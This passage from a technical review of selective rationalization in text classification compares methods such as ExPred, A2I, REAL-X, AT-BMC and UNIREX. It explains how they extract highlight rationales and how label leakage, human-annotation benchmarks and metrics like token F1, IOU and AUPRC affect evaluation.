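The label-aware selector alone raised accuracy on full reviews by five points but lowered precision by almost 18. On the shorter passages, a classifier recovered the label from the unselected words 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% when words were removed at random, so the selector had evidently missed most of the evidence. Adding the second predictor restored the precision with little loss of accuracy.

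After both changes, the remaining text was also less informative to people. Two evaluators guessed the right label from it 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Lei and colleagues' model.

Even so, predictions from the unselected words were correct 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a classifier given no text. Eight words may be too few to hold all the evidence in a passage. The penalty also cannot control how the predictor uses the selection. If the selector picks "dull mess" along with the comma, the second predictor may fail as intended while the first still relies on the comma.

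### Sharing an encoder or training separately

Another remedy, FR (for "folded rationalization"), makes the selector and predictor share one text encoder. The encoder also has to process full texts for the selector, which makes it harder for the predictor to specialise in a few meaningless tokens, though the selector can still use such tokens to signal the label. In tests by Liu and colleagues with about 20% of the words selected, sharing the encoder raised token F1 from 72.1 to 80.2 for beer appearance and from 49.8 to 69.4 for aroma, but lowered it from 58.8 to 51.7 for palate.

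Training the predictor separately from the selector prevents the two from developing a code. In Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X method, the predictor learns from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. This masking is unrelated to the label, so the predictor cannot learn to infer the label from which features are hidden. The selector then has to find features that this predictor can use.

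On handwritten digits, REAL-X was right 93.8% of the time. The independent evaluator was right 86.7% of the time when given the pixels REAL-X selected, compared with 11.4% when given L2X's. Two radiologists ranked the highlights of four methods on 50 chest X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08.

The predictor in REAL-X has to handle any combination of visible features, and the number of combinations doubles with every feature added, which makes the task hard for long documents. Training the predictor separately also doesn't prevent the selector from determining the label before the predictor sees any text. If a review contains both praise and criticism, a predictor that correctly classifies the text it receives will output "positive" for the praise and "negative" for the criticism, so the selector can still determine the label by choosing which passage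 to show.

FRESH also trains its parts separately, but its final classifier learns from the selected text, so it can learn any code the selections contain. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to testing explanations with a model retrained on them. However, FRESH does not reward its selector for inventing a code, which may explain why its masks usually revealed less about the label in Jacovi and Goldberg's test.

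### False correlations in clean data

Liu and colleagues found that the selector can create an association between a meaningless token and a label even if the training data contains none.

Suppose we have 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every review contains a full stop, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, so 60% of the full stops the predictor receives come from positive reviews. The predictor begins to treat a full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. This rewards the selector for picking full stops more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones, which strengthens the correlation with each round.

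In probability terms, a token T can be independent of the label Y in the data, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y), but depend on it once we take account of the selector g:

P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y)

Earlier methods treated the selected examples as though they were an unbiased sample of the data.

To support this account, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real evidence.

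The experiment shows that a predictor can learn from almost meaningless selections, but it does not show that the selector had created a systematic correlation. The predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorised the fragments, which would average about 14 words. The 58% figure may also be too low, because a model trained on full reviews has not learned to classify fragments.

Their correction, called A2I, gives better evidence. It adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick the full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to give each label a probability of 50% when it receives the attacker's selection. Without this last step, the attacker succeeded very often, so the predictors had learned patterns that also occurred in reviews with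 the opposite label. Adding the step reduced the attacker's success rate to around 50%.

The table gives token F1 with about 10% of the words selected. "Standard" is Lei and colleagues' design.

| Reviews | Standard | Standard with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
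| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

A2I improved every score, although some gains over FR are under one point and each result comes from a single random seed. The drop in successful attacks is more direct evidence than token F1 that the predictors had stopped relying on meaningless patterns.

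One possible objection is that the attacker could find genuine criticism in a positive review, and so teach the predictor to ignore real evidence. Liu and colleagues calculated what would happen to a positive phrase that the selector picks from a share P₁ of positive reviews and the attacker picks from a share P₂ of negative ones. The predictor's probability for "positive" settles at:

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

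If P₁ ≥ P₂, this is at least 0.75, so the predictor still treats the phrase as positive. By the same formula, the probability for a full stop also settles at 0.75 if the selector picks it from every positive review and the attacker picks it from every negative one. A2I therefore makes a meaningless code less rewarding than clear evidence, but does not rule it out.

### Why larger encoders can make it worse

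*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* compares the rationales of pretrained language models with those of older networks on beer aroma. With Lei and colleagues' design, token F1 was 41.8 for a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 for a three-layer one and 32.0 for BERT. With FR, the scores were 50.2, 53.7 and 39.5, respectively.

In 47.7% of test reviews, the BERT version predicted the right label from a rationale that overlapped with the human one by at most 20% and was at least 30% punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. Ordinary sentences also contain many of these, so the 30% threshold is easy to meet. Raising it to 50% reduced the share of reviews to 12.4%.

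The researchers attribute the problem to the way BERT mixes information between tokens, which leaves the tokens' vectors very similar by the last layer. They measured how much the vectors varied within a sentence by summing the variance of every dimension, and the total was much smaller in the final layer than in earlier ones. If the vectors for "dull" and the comma are nearly the same, the selector has little basis for choosing between them.

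Their method, PLMR, splits one language model in two. In BERT, the first seven of the 12 layers select the rationale, while the token vectors still differ from one another, and the other five predict the label. Two of the selecting layers also discard irrelevant tokens. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and another loss term compares its predictions from the full text with those from the rationale. On the same beer aroma data, PLMR reached a token F1 of 64.0, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier method using BERT.

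The split may weaken the guarantee, however. The later layers of a language model normally receive vectors from the earlier layers, not words. If PLMR passes on the selected tokens' vectors, those vectors already contain information from the discarded text. The highlights would match human ones better, but the predictor would no longer depend on the highlighted words alone.

### Leaving out the deciding feature

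Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose between the scan and the X-ray, but leave troponin itself out of the selection. The predictor can then infer from the selected test whether the level was abnormal.

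Their proof assumes that each case uses a distinct set of features. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extend it to what they call switch features, which matter only through the range in which their values fall. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Temperature matters every day, but only because it divides the days into these two groups.

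Many methods replace unselected values with zero. The selector can therefore leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a zero in that position means "warm". The predictions stay equally accurate, but the penalty is smaller because the model selects one fewer feature on warm days. The result also holds for numerical predictions and for any number of labels.

The selector can do this for whichever range is most common. If 80% of days are warm, a model can omit temperature from 80% of its explanations without losing accuracy. Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a switch feature had two equally likely ranges. The jointly trained methods L2X and INVASE identified the feature as important in about 58% and 51% of cases, both close to the expected 50%. REAL-X identified it in every case.

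Their own method, Hide&Seek, also had a median of 100%, but it trains both parts together. It replaces hidden values with random values of the same feature from the data. A hidden temperature might become 12°C or 27°C, so the predictor can't easily tell that anything is missing. The method can also replace part of a value, which makes the selection differentiable:

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

Here xⱼ is the real value, x̂ⱼ is the random one, and mⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates the feature's importance.

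Leakage would be impossible if the selection were strictly yes or no and each random replacement value were consistent with the values left visible. Such values are hard to generate, so Hide&Seek draws each one independently. A predictor could in principle detect an inconsistent replacement, but it would first have to learn how the features normally occur together. In tests with correlated features, the method still identified the switch feature more than 99.4% of the time.

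Ellinson and colleagues ran their tests on tables of numbers, images and gene data, but not on text. Independent replacements would probably be less effective on text, because replacing "dull mess" with random words would usually produce an odd sentence, and a pretrained language model has already learned which words normally occur together.

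## ExPred and other models trained on labels and human rationales together

ExPred, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, trains its selector on both labels and human rationales. It predicts the label from the full text while learning to highlight, then predicts it again from the highlight alone. A selector trained only on labels may choose text that means nothing to people. Lehman and colleagues trained their selector for clinical trial reports only on human rationales, so it got no signal about which passages help to predict the label.

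### One encoder with two heads

ExPred's selector starts with BERT, which takes up to 512 tokens and turns each one into a vector of 768 numbers. For fact-checking and reading comprehension, the input contains the claim or question as well as the passage. The vector for a special marker at the start of the input serves as a summary of the whole text.

Two separate heads use these vectors:

- The label head is a small neural network that predicts the label from the summary vector.
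- The token head estimates the probability that each word belongs in the rationale. It begins with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer that processes the token vectors in order, so the decision about one word can depend on the words around it.

Training adds up the errors of both heads:

L = L_task + λ L_exp

L_task is the cross-entropy loss for the label, L_exp measures how far the token head's probabilities are from the human rationale, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Both heads share a BERT encoder, so it has to learn features that suit both tasks.

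Most words in a text lie outside the human rationale, so the token head could achieve a fairly low loss by marking nothing. Zhang and colleagues write that they gave the rarer rationale words more weight to prevent this. However, the formula they printed does the opposite:

L_exp = (1 / |S|) Σ |S_tᵢ| × BCE(pᵢ, tᵢ)

Here |S| is the number of tokens, tᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked token i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted probability. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, and |S_tᵢ| is the number of tokens with the same mark as token i. In the ten-token film review, where the human rationale might be "dull mess", the two versions give these weights:

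| | Each marked token | Each unmarked token | Both marked tokens together | All eight unmarked tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | 2 | 8 | 4 | 64 |
| Weights as described in words | 10/2 = 5 | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10 | 10 |

The weights as described balance the two groups, but the weights as printed push the model even further towards marking nothing. The formula is probably a misprint, because ExPred marks more words than the annotators did on two of the three datasets, which would be surprising if training had favoured unmarked words so strongly. Only the published training code can show which weights produced the results.

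### Predicting again from the highlight

After training the selector, ExPred replaces every unselected word with a full stop. If the selector picks "dull mess", the review becomes ". . . . dull mess . . . .", and a separate BERT classifier predicts the label from that. Zhang and colleagues chose full stops over deletion to keep the structure of the text.

Zhang and colleagues trained the final predictor only on examples that the label head classified correctly, to keep errors in the selector from spreading to the predictor. They did not filter the validation and test data this way, because users of a deployed model would not know which of its predictions were wrong.

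ExPred also trains its predictor on the selector's own highlights. Lehman and colleagues had trained theirs on human rationales, and BERT-to-BERT, a similar pipeline from the ERASER benchmark, does the same. Those predictors received machine-made highlights only during testing.

In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, ExPred's predictor almost certainly receives the claim as well as the highlight. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, trained a BERT classifier on the articles without the claims, and it was right only 56% of the time. ExPred could not have done so much better without the claim. The highlight therefore limits only how much of the article the predictor sees.

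### What each part contributes

The table compares ExPred with versions that lack one of its parts. Label F1 is the macro-F1 of the predicted labels, and token F1 measures the overlap between predicted and human rationales. The last two rows show BERT classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on either human rationales or the full text.

| Model | Movies, label F1 | Movies, token F1 | FEVER, label F1 | FEVER, token F1 | MultiRC, label F1 | MultiRC, token F1 |
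|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExPred | 0.915 | 0.348 | 0.894 | 0.837 | 0.698 | 0.640 |
| Label head only | 0.884 | 0.348 | 0.907 | 0.837 | 0.718 | 0.640 |
| ExPred without label supervision | 0.814 | 0.142 | 0.795 | 0.801 | 0.725 | 0.609 |
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | 0.860 | 0.145 | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.633 | 0.412 |
| Human rationales | 0.899 | 1 | 0.921 | 1 | 0.759 | 1 |
| Full text | 0.894 | – | 0.916 | – | 0.708 | – |

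Predicting again from the highlight raised label F1 by 3.1 points on film reviews, but lowered it by 1.3 points on FEVER and 2.0 points on MultiRC. The gain is the least certain of these differences because the film test set has only 200 reviews, so 3.1 points is about six reviews. The other two test sets have thousands of examples. For most purposes, the extra prediction slightly lowers accuracy but limits what the predictor can use.

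Training the selector on labels made its highlights more like human ones on all three datasets, especially on film reviews. Without label supervision, label F1 was about ten points lower on film reviews and FEVER, but 2.7 points higher on MultiRC. Removing the label head presumably also removes the filter on the predictor's training examples, so this comparison may reflect both changes.

Token F1 is low on film reviews because ExPred finds only 28% of the words that the annotators marked, although about 61% of the words it highlights are also in the human rationale. Its highlights average 86 words, compared with 241 for the human rationales. Annotators had to mark everything that supported the label in the test reviews but not in the training reviews, so ExPred learned from sparser highlights than the ones used to score it. BERT's limit of 512 tokens probably makes the problem worse, since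 the average review is longer than that.

On average, ExPred marks 45 words on FEVER, where the annotators marked 40, and 56 words on MultiRC, where they marked 50. It finds most of the human rationale on both datasets, with a recall of 0.908 on FEVER and 0.704 on MultiRC.

### Setting the balance

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest sum of label F1 and token F1 on the validation data. The values were 5 for film reviews, 2 for FEVER and 20 for MultiRC. The two losses are on different scales, so a λ of 20 does not make the highlight 20 times as important as the label.

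The total was fairly stable for values between 1 and 50. Above 50, label F1 fell rapidly. At those values, the label loss has so little influence that the selector becomes similar to the version without label supervision, which also did badly on film reviews and FEVER. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best setting using only 10% of the FEVER training data and 25% of the MultiRC training data, so the best values for the full datasets may differ.

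Adding the two scores gives a point of token F1 the same weight as a point of label F1. A hospital that mainly needs accurate codes might choose a smaller λ than one whose staff check every highlighted passage. Neither score measures faithfulness, so this search could not identify the λ that gives the most faithful highlights.

### Whether ExPred's highlights explain its labels

The label head and the token head work in parallel on the output of a shared encoder, enc. For a text x, the label is f(enc(x)) and the highlight is g(enc(x)). If we replaced g with a function that marks random words, the label head's prediction would stay the same, so the highlight does not have to explain that prediction.

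The two heads are probably connected to some degree, because they share an encoder and learn from the same features. But BERT's vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and the heads can rely on different ones.

The final prediction is more closely tied to the highlight, because the predictor cannot read the unselected words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each prediction can be attributed unambiguously to its highlight. That conclusion does not account for label leakage, which is also possible in other select-then-predict models and occurs when the choice of which words to highlight reveals the label. They did not test for leakage, so what follows is an inference from the design.

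ExPred's predictor sends no training signal back to the selector, so the two cannot jointly learn to encode the label in the choice of words. But training still encourages the selector to infer the label before choosing any words, in at least two ways. First, the label loss trains its encoder to predict the label. Second, annotators marked text that supports the correct label, so when a review contains both praise and criticism, predicting which of the two they marked requires inferring the label. This may be why label supervision improved the highlights so much on film reviews, where mixed opinions are common.

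The predictor could then infer that decision from the full stops, which show where each selected word stood and how many words separated it from the next. If the selector tends to mark the opening of positive reviews and the ending of negative ones, the predictor can use the position of the selected words as well as the words themselves.

Training only on correctly classified examples could strengthen this signal. Suppose the label head classifies 900 of 1,000 training reviews correctly, and the position of the highlight always follows the label head's prediction. Across all 1,000 reviews, the position matches the true label 90% of the time. After the filter removes the 100 errors, it matches every time, and the predictor learns to rely on it completely. The label head still makes mistakes on test reviews, and the predictor would repeat them.

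The published results are consistent with some leakage but do not establish it. On FEVER, label supervision raised token F1 by less than four points and label F1 by almost ten, which could mean that the selection had begun to reveal the label. But recall also rose from 0.816 to 0.908, so the predictor received more of the real evidence. BERT-to-BERT, whose selector had no label supervision, also reached a label F1 of 0.877 with highlights of similar quality. On MultiRC, label supervision lowered label F1, so substantial leakage is unlikely there.

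### How to check for leakage

Holvoet, whose thesis supervisors included one of ExPred's developers, proposed a measure for this problem:

u = accuracy of the model's own predictor − accuracy of a separately trained predictor

Both predictors receive the same selected text, so a large gap between their results suggests that the model's own predictor relies on something other than the evidence in that text. The same reasoning applies to the separate evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained.

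Holvoet tested this on FEVER with Sparse IB, which trains its selector and predictor jointly and without human rationales. The selector chooses tokens from both the claim and the article. The average gap was 21 percentage points when it kept 10% of the tokens and 11 points when it kept 20%. Results varied widely between training runs. Some runs kept only 2% to 4% of the claim and were still right about three quarters of the time, even though checking a claim requires knowing what it says.

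Holvoet then penalised the selector for choosing any words from the claim. The best model that kept 10% of the tokens selected none of the claim but was still right on 82% of the validation examples. A separately trained BERT classifier given the same selections was right on 49% of them, no better than guessing. For a claim about Papua, one model kept little more than the words "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia" in various orders, and correctly predicted that the article supported the claim.

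This is good evidence that jointly trained models can leak labels. It is weaker evidence about ExPred, whose predictor starts training only after the selector has finished. The measure can also overstate leakage, because Holvoet's comparison classifier was trained on full texts, not fragments.

Holvoet also added the difference between the two predictors' outputs to the training loss. This reduced the average gap from 21 to 8 points at 10% of the tokens and from 11 to 3 points at 20%, with similar accuracy. Part of the improvement is expected because training rewards agreement with the same kind of classifier that later does the scoring.

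Three experiments could check ExPred more directly:

1. Replace every selected word with the same neutral symbol, keep the full stops, and train a classifier on the resulting pattern. If it predicts labels well, the positions alone give them away. Jacovi and Goldberg ran a similar test on other models.
2. Delete the full stops, join the selected words together and retrain the predictor. A large fall in label F1 would suggest that it had relied on position, although some of the fall could come from the loss of sentence structure.
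3. Give ExPred's highlights to a predictor that has learned only from human rationales. Zhang and colleagues trained one, but report its scores only on human rationales.

None of these would detect a selector that computes the label first and then picks sensible words to match. To detect one, we would have to edit the unselected text and check whether the selection and the label change.

### Choosing the highlight after the label

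*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* connects the two heads that ExPred keeps apart. Its model, AT-BMC, predicts the label first and then uses it to look for a rationale. Training maximises the probability of both:

log p(y | x) + log p(e | y, x)

AT-BMC learns a vector for each label and adds the predicted label's vector to every token vector before selecting the words to highlight. A mixed review can therefore get one highlight for "positive" and another for "negative". A user could also switch the label by hand to see which words the model would highlight for the opposite label.

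AT-BMC marks rationale words with a conditional random field, which scores whole sequences of marked and unmarked words, so it can learn that rationales usually come in phrases. An additional loss trains the model to match the first word of each rationale with its last. The model also trains on reviews in which names, places and numbers outside the rationale have been replaced, and on word vectors with small changes chosen to make classification harder.

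The table gives test results for the complete model and for versions that each lack one part. The film dataset combines 1,800 reviews that have both labels and human rationales with a large set that has only labels, so the scores are not comparable with ExPred's.

| Version | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, token F1 | MultiRC, accuracy | MultiRC, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 94.0% | 0.506 | 67.7% | 0.573 |
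| Without the predicted label | 93.7% | 0.498 | 65.3% | 0.562 |
| Without matching of first and last words | 93.8% | 0.474 | 67.2% | 0.557 |
| Without altered texts and vectors | 93.1% | 0.477 | 63.9% | 0.547 |
| Complete model with a larger encoder | 95.8% | 0.596 | 76.4% | 0.648 |

Giving the token head the predicted label improved token F1 by only about one point, which suggests that the shared encoder already provides most of the label information the head needs. Using a larger encoder, RoBERTa-large, helped far more than any of the special training methods.

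Two annotators also judged whether the highlights were relevant to the label in 50 correctly classified examples from each dataset. They accepted 45 highlights from one dataset and 47 from the other. Without the matching of first and last words, the numbers fell to 39 and 42. The check included no misclassified examples, so it doesn't show how relevant the highlights are when the label is wrong.

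AT-BMC's highlights could mislead when its label is wrong. During training, the model receives the correct label together with the text that people marked for it. If it later labels a positive review negative, it will search for criticism to highlight, because that is what it has learned to mark for that label. Any complaint in the review could then make the wrong label look justified. The highlighted text would support "negative" without showing why the model predicted it.

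In an error analysis of 50 film reviews, the most common problem, in 48% of cases, was that the highlights were short, scattered fragments that overlapped with the human rationale. In another 24%, the annotators had left out relevant text. For example, AT-BMC marked both "it's a very impressive film" and "wonderfully presented story", but the annotators had marked only the first. Token F1 counts the extra phrase as an error, although most readers would accept it.

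### Training a classifier to depend on its highlights

ExPred limits what the predictor can read, while AT-BMC lets the classifier use any of the text. The *UNIREX* classifier also reads the full text, but training encourages it to rely on the highlighted words.

To do this, it uses two common measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted class's probability falls when we remove the rationale, and higher values are better. Sufficiency is how far the probability falls when we keep only the rationale, and lower values are better. UNIREX adds a loss for each of them, along with one for overlap with human rationales:

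L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

The α values set the importance of each goal. If CE is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label and r is the highlight, then the comprehensiveness loss is

L_comp = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x without r)) + m

Suppose the margin m is 1 and the classifier's loss on the full film review is 0.1. If removing "dull mess" raises the loss only to 0.4, the difference is −0.3 and L_comp is −0.3 + 1 = 0.7. If removing it raises the loss to 1.5, the difference is −1.4, which the margin limits to −1, and L_comp is zero. The margin stops training from making the classifier worse and worse on the remaining text. The sufficiency loss works the same way, but penalises a classifier that does much worse on the highlight alone than on the full text.

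UNIREX averages these losses over highlights of different lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. Picking the top-scoring tokens has no useful gradient, so when the classifier and the highlighter are separate networks, the two faithfulness losses change only the classifier, and the highlighter learns only from human rationales. In effect, UNIREX adjusts the classifier to depend on words that people would highlight, rather than adjusting the highlights to explain the classifier. When the classifier and the highlighter share an encoder, the faithfulness losses also influence the highlighter indirectly.

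The results for film reviews show why training on human rationales isn't enough:

| Version | Label F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with gradient-based highlights | 0.953 | 0.364 | 0.134 | 0.219 |
| Separate highlighter, human rationales only | 0.958 | 0.895 | 0.024 | 0.238 |
| Separate highlighter, all goals | 0.943 | 0.887 | 0.283 | 0.216 |
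| Shared encoder, all goals | 0.948 | 0.862 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Gradient-based highlights, faithfulness losses only | 0.933 | 0.363 | 0.505 | 0.122 |

The highlighter trained only on human rationales had the highest token F1, but removing its highlights lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of only 0.024, a drop known as comprehensiveness. The classifier evidently had plenty of other evidence in the remaining text. Adding the faithfulness losses raised comprehensiveness to 0.283 with almost no loss of token F1, although comprehensiveness varied greatly across three training runs. On MultiRC, the same change raised it only from 0.127 to 0.135.

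Highlights trained for faithfulness alone scored much better on both faithfulness measures but overlapped much less with human rationales, so optimising all the goals together gives a compromise. UNIREX's token F1 scores are not comparable with ExPred's because UNIREX uses an encoder that can read 4,096 tokens. Even its gradient-based highlights, which involved no human rationales, score higher on film reviews than ExPred's.

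### Training on the test

UNIREX trains its classifier on the same measures used to evaluate it, which makes high scores less convincing. A classifier could raise its comprehensiveness score by becoming less confident when any words are missing, not just the highlighted ones.

An experiment in *UNIREX* suggests that this happens to some extent. On film-review sentences, a classifier trained with randomly chosen highlights scored 0.171 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.119 for gradient-based highlights from an ordinary classifier. The first classifier had no way to predict which words would be picked at random from a new sentence, so the most likely explanation is a general sensitivity to missing words. Its sufficiency was worse, at 0.327 compared with 0.258, so training on both measures makes the trick harder to use. Gradient-based highlights also did much better than random ones after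 the same training, scoring 0.292 for comprehensiveness and 0.171 for sufficiency.

The overall ranking in *UNIREX* depends on the weights given to faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy. The paper weights them equally, after rescaling every score so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. By this measure, its best version beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 32.9%. But on film reviews, the version trained only on human rationales got 0.667 overall with a faithfulness score of 0.024, while FRESH, which predicts from selected text alone, got 0.645 overall with a faithfulness score of 0.732. The separate scores are therefore more useful to someone who needs highlights that show what the model used.

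*UNIREX* also reports a small study in which five annotators read 50 film-review sentences with highlights and guessed which label the model had predicted. They were right 83.6% of the time with highlights from the version that used separate networks and all the goals. The annotators were right only 41.2% of the time with highlights from A2R, a select-then-predict model to which the researchers had added training on human rationales, even though A2R's highlights closely matched human ones.

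A2R had often predicted the wrong label from sensible words. It labelled the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" positive, and all five annotators gave its highlight the lowest rating for agreement with the label. The figure of 41.2% is surprisingly low for a model that was right on 81% of the full test set, so the sample may have been unusual. Still, the example shows that a highlight can score well on token F1 and contradict the label it is supposed to support, because token F1 compares the highlight with text that people marked for the correct label, whatever label the model chose.

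### Learning from fewer human rationales

All these models need people to mark passages, which takes more work than assigning labels. AT-BMC and UNIREX can learn from data in which only some texts have human rationales, by leaving out the highlighting loss for the rest.

AT-BMC still reached a token F1 above 0.40 with human rationales for 5% of the film reviews that originally had them. UNIREX used human rationales for as little as 0.5% of its film-review sentences (about 35), repeating them to fill half of each training batch. Its ranking of words by importance was compared with people's using the area under the precision–recall curve. It scored about 0.75, compared with 0.86 when every sentence had a human rationale.

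Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, replaced most of the human rationales with automatic ones. As in ExPred, the selector and predictor share an encoder, and the loss adds a label term to a weighted rationale term. However, the model selects whole sentences, and the automatic rationales come from a separate natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

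Yeo and colleagues first trained the inference model on 10% of the human rationales. The model then compared every sentence in the training data with the claim or question, and the selector learned to pick the sentences that agreed with the correct label. For example, a sentence reporting $20.3 million counts as support for the claim that *Kung Fu Panda* made more than $1 million on its opening day. The table compares this method with training on all the human rationales and with Sparse IB, which used none. BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Sentence F1 measures overlap with the sentences that annotators marked.

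| Method | FEVER, label F1 | FEVER, sentence F1 | MultiRC, label F1 | MultiRC, sentence F1 | BoolQ, label F1 | BoolQ, sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.918 | – | 0.720 | – | 0.530 | – |
| All human rationales | 0.884 | 0.834 | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.659 | 0.760 |
| 10% and inference model | 0.926 | 0.801 | 0.686 | 0.564 | 0.514 | 0.296 |
| No human rationales | 0.859 | 0.389 | 0.630 | 0.231 | 0.635 | 0.103 |

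On FEVER, training with a tenth of the human rationales produced almost the same highlights as training with the full set, and more accurate labels. The method did badly on BoolQ, where human rationales can span six consecutive sentences. The inference model processes each sentence separately, so it misses sentences that matter only in context. The selector picked a fifth as many sentences as the annotators had.

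Yeo and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, because they assumed that a model whose predictor receives only the selected text is faithful by design. Holvoet's results show that this assumption can fail. It also needs testing because the automatic marks depend on the correct label, so a selector that learns to reproduce them has to predict that label before it selects the evidence.

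## Measuring agreement with human annotations

Researchers score ExPred and similar models by comparing their highlights with text that people have marked as supporting the label. Much of that text comes from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. The marking differs so much between these datasets that the same score can mean very different things.

### The ERASER datasets

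| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | What annotators marked | Share of text marked | All evidence marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment increase, decrease or not change an outcome? | 4,761 | Short passages | 1.3% | In some test articles |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | 3,583 | Longer passages | 6.6% | In 199 test articles |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | Phrases | 9.4% | In the test reviews |
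| FEVER | Does an article support or refute a claim? | 327 | Sentences | 20.0% | More or less |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question true? | 303 | Sentences | 17.4% | More or less |
| CoS-E | Commonsense questions with five possible answers | 28 | Words and phrases | 26.6% | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | Words | 27.3% | More or less |

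In the training data, annotators marked about one token in 75 in a clinical trial article, so a model has to find a short passage in a long document. In e-SNLI, it only has to choose among 16 words.

The marks also depend on the instructions annotators receive. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but could highlight words only in the second if the pair was neutral. A model that highlights a word in the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore loses points even if the word is relevant.

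### Counting partial matches

Requiring an exact match would be harsh, since one extra word spoils the match but rarely changes the meaning. DeYoung and colleagues instead borrow a measure from computer vision called intersection over union (IOU):

IOU = number of tokens in both spans / number of tokens in either span

A span is an unbroken run of tokens. A model's span counts as a match if its intersection over union (IOU) with any annotated span is greater than 0.5. IOU F1 combines precision and recall as token F1 does, but counts matched spans instead of tokens.

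In the ten-token film review, the annotator marked "is a dull mess" and the model marked "dull mess from". The two spans share two tokens and cover five in total, so the IOU is 2/5, or 0.4. That is below the threshold, so the model gets an IOU F1 of zero even though its token F1 is 0.57. Marking "dull mess" would also fail, because its IOU would be exactly 0.5 and the IOU must exceed the threshold. Marking "a dull mess" would give 0.75 and full credit.

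When the annotator and the model each mark one span, the two measures are directly related:

IOU = token F1 / (2 − token F1)

The threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a token F1 of 2/3. A highlight just above that level receives the same score as a perfect match, while one just below it scores zero.

The measures can diverge further when there are several spans. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that Lei and colleagues' design, trained without human rationales, had a token F1 of 0.322 but an IOU F1 of only 0.012, as we would expect if it picked scattered words from the right phrases. On FEVER, where both the annotators and the BERT-to-BERT pipeline selected whole sentences, the pipeline had a token F1 of 0.812 and an IOU F1 of 0.835.

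### Scoring a ranking

Attention, gradients and LIME give every token a score but don't determine how many tokens to highlight. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes precision and recall across all score cut-offs, so there is no need to choose one. Lowering the cut-off highlights more tokens, which raises recall but usually lowers precision.

Suppose a method ranks the tokens in the film review as follows:

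| Rank | Token | Marked by annotator | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | mess | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | start | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | a | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | film | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | is | Yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |

One common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each marked token, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 4 ≈ 0.85.

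The AUPRC of a random ranking is roughly the share of tokens that annotators marked, so scores are hard to compare between datasets. In ERASER, random rankings scored 0.259 on film reviews and 0.014 on Evidence Inference. A score of 0.28 would be barely better than chance on film reviews but 20 times chance on Evidence Inference.

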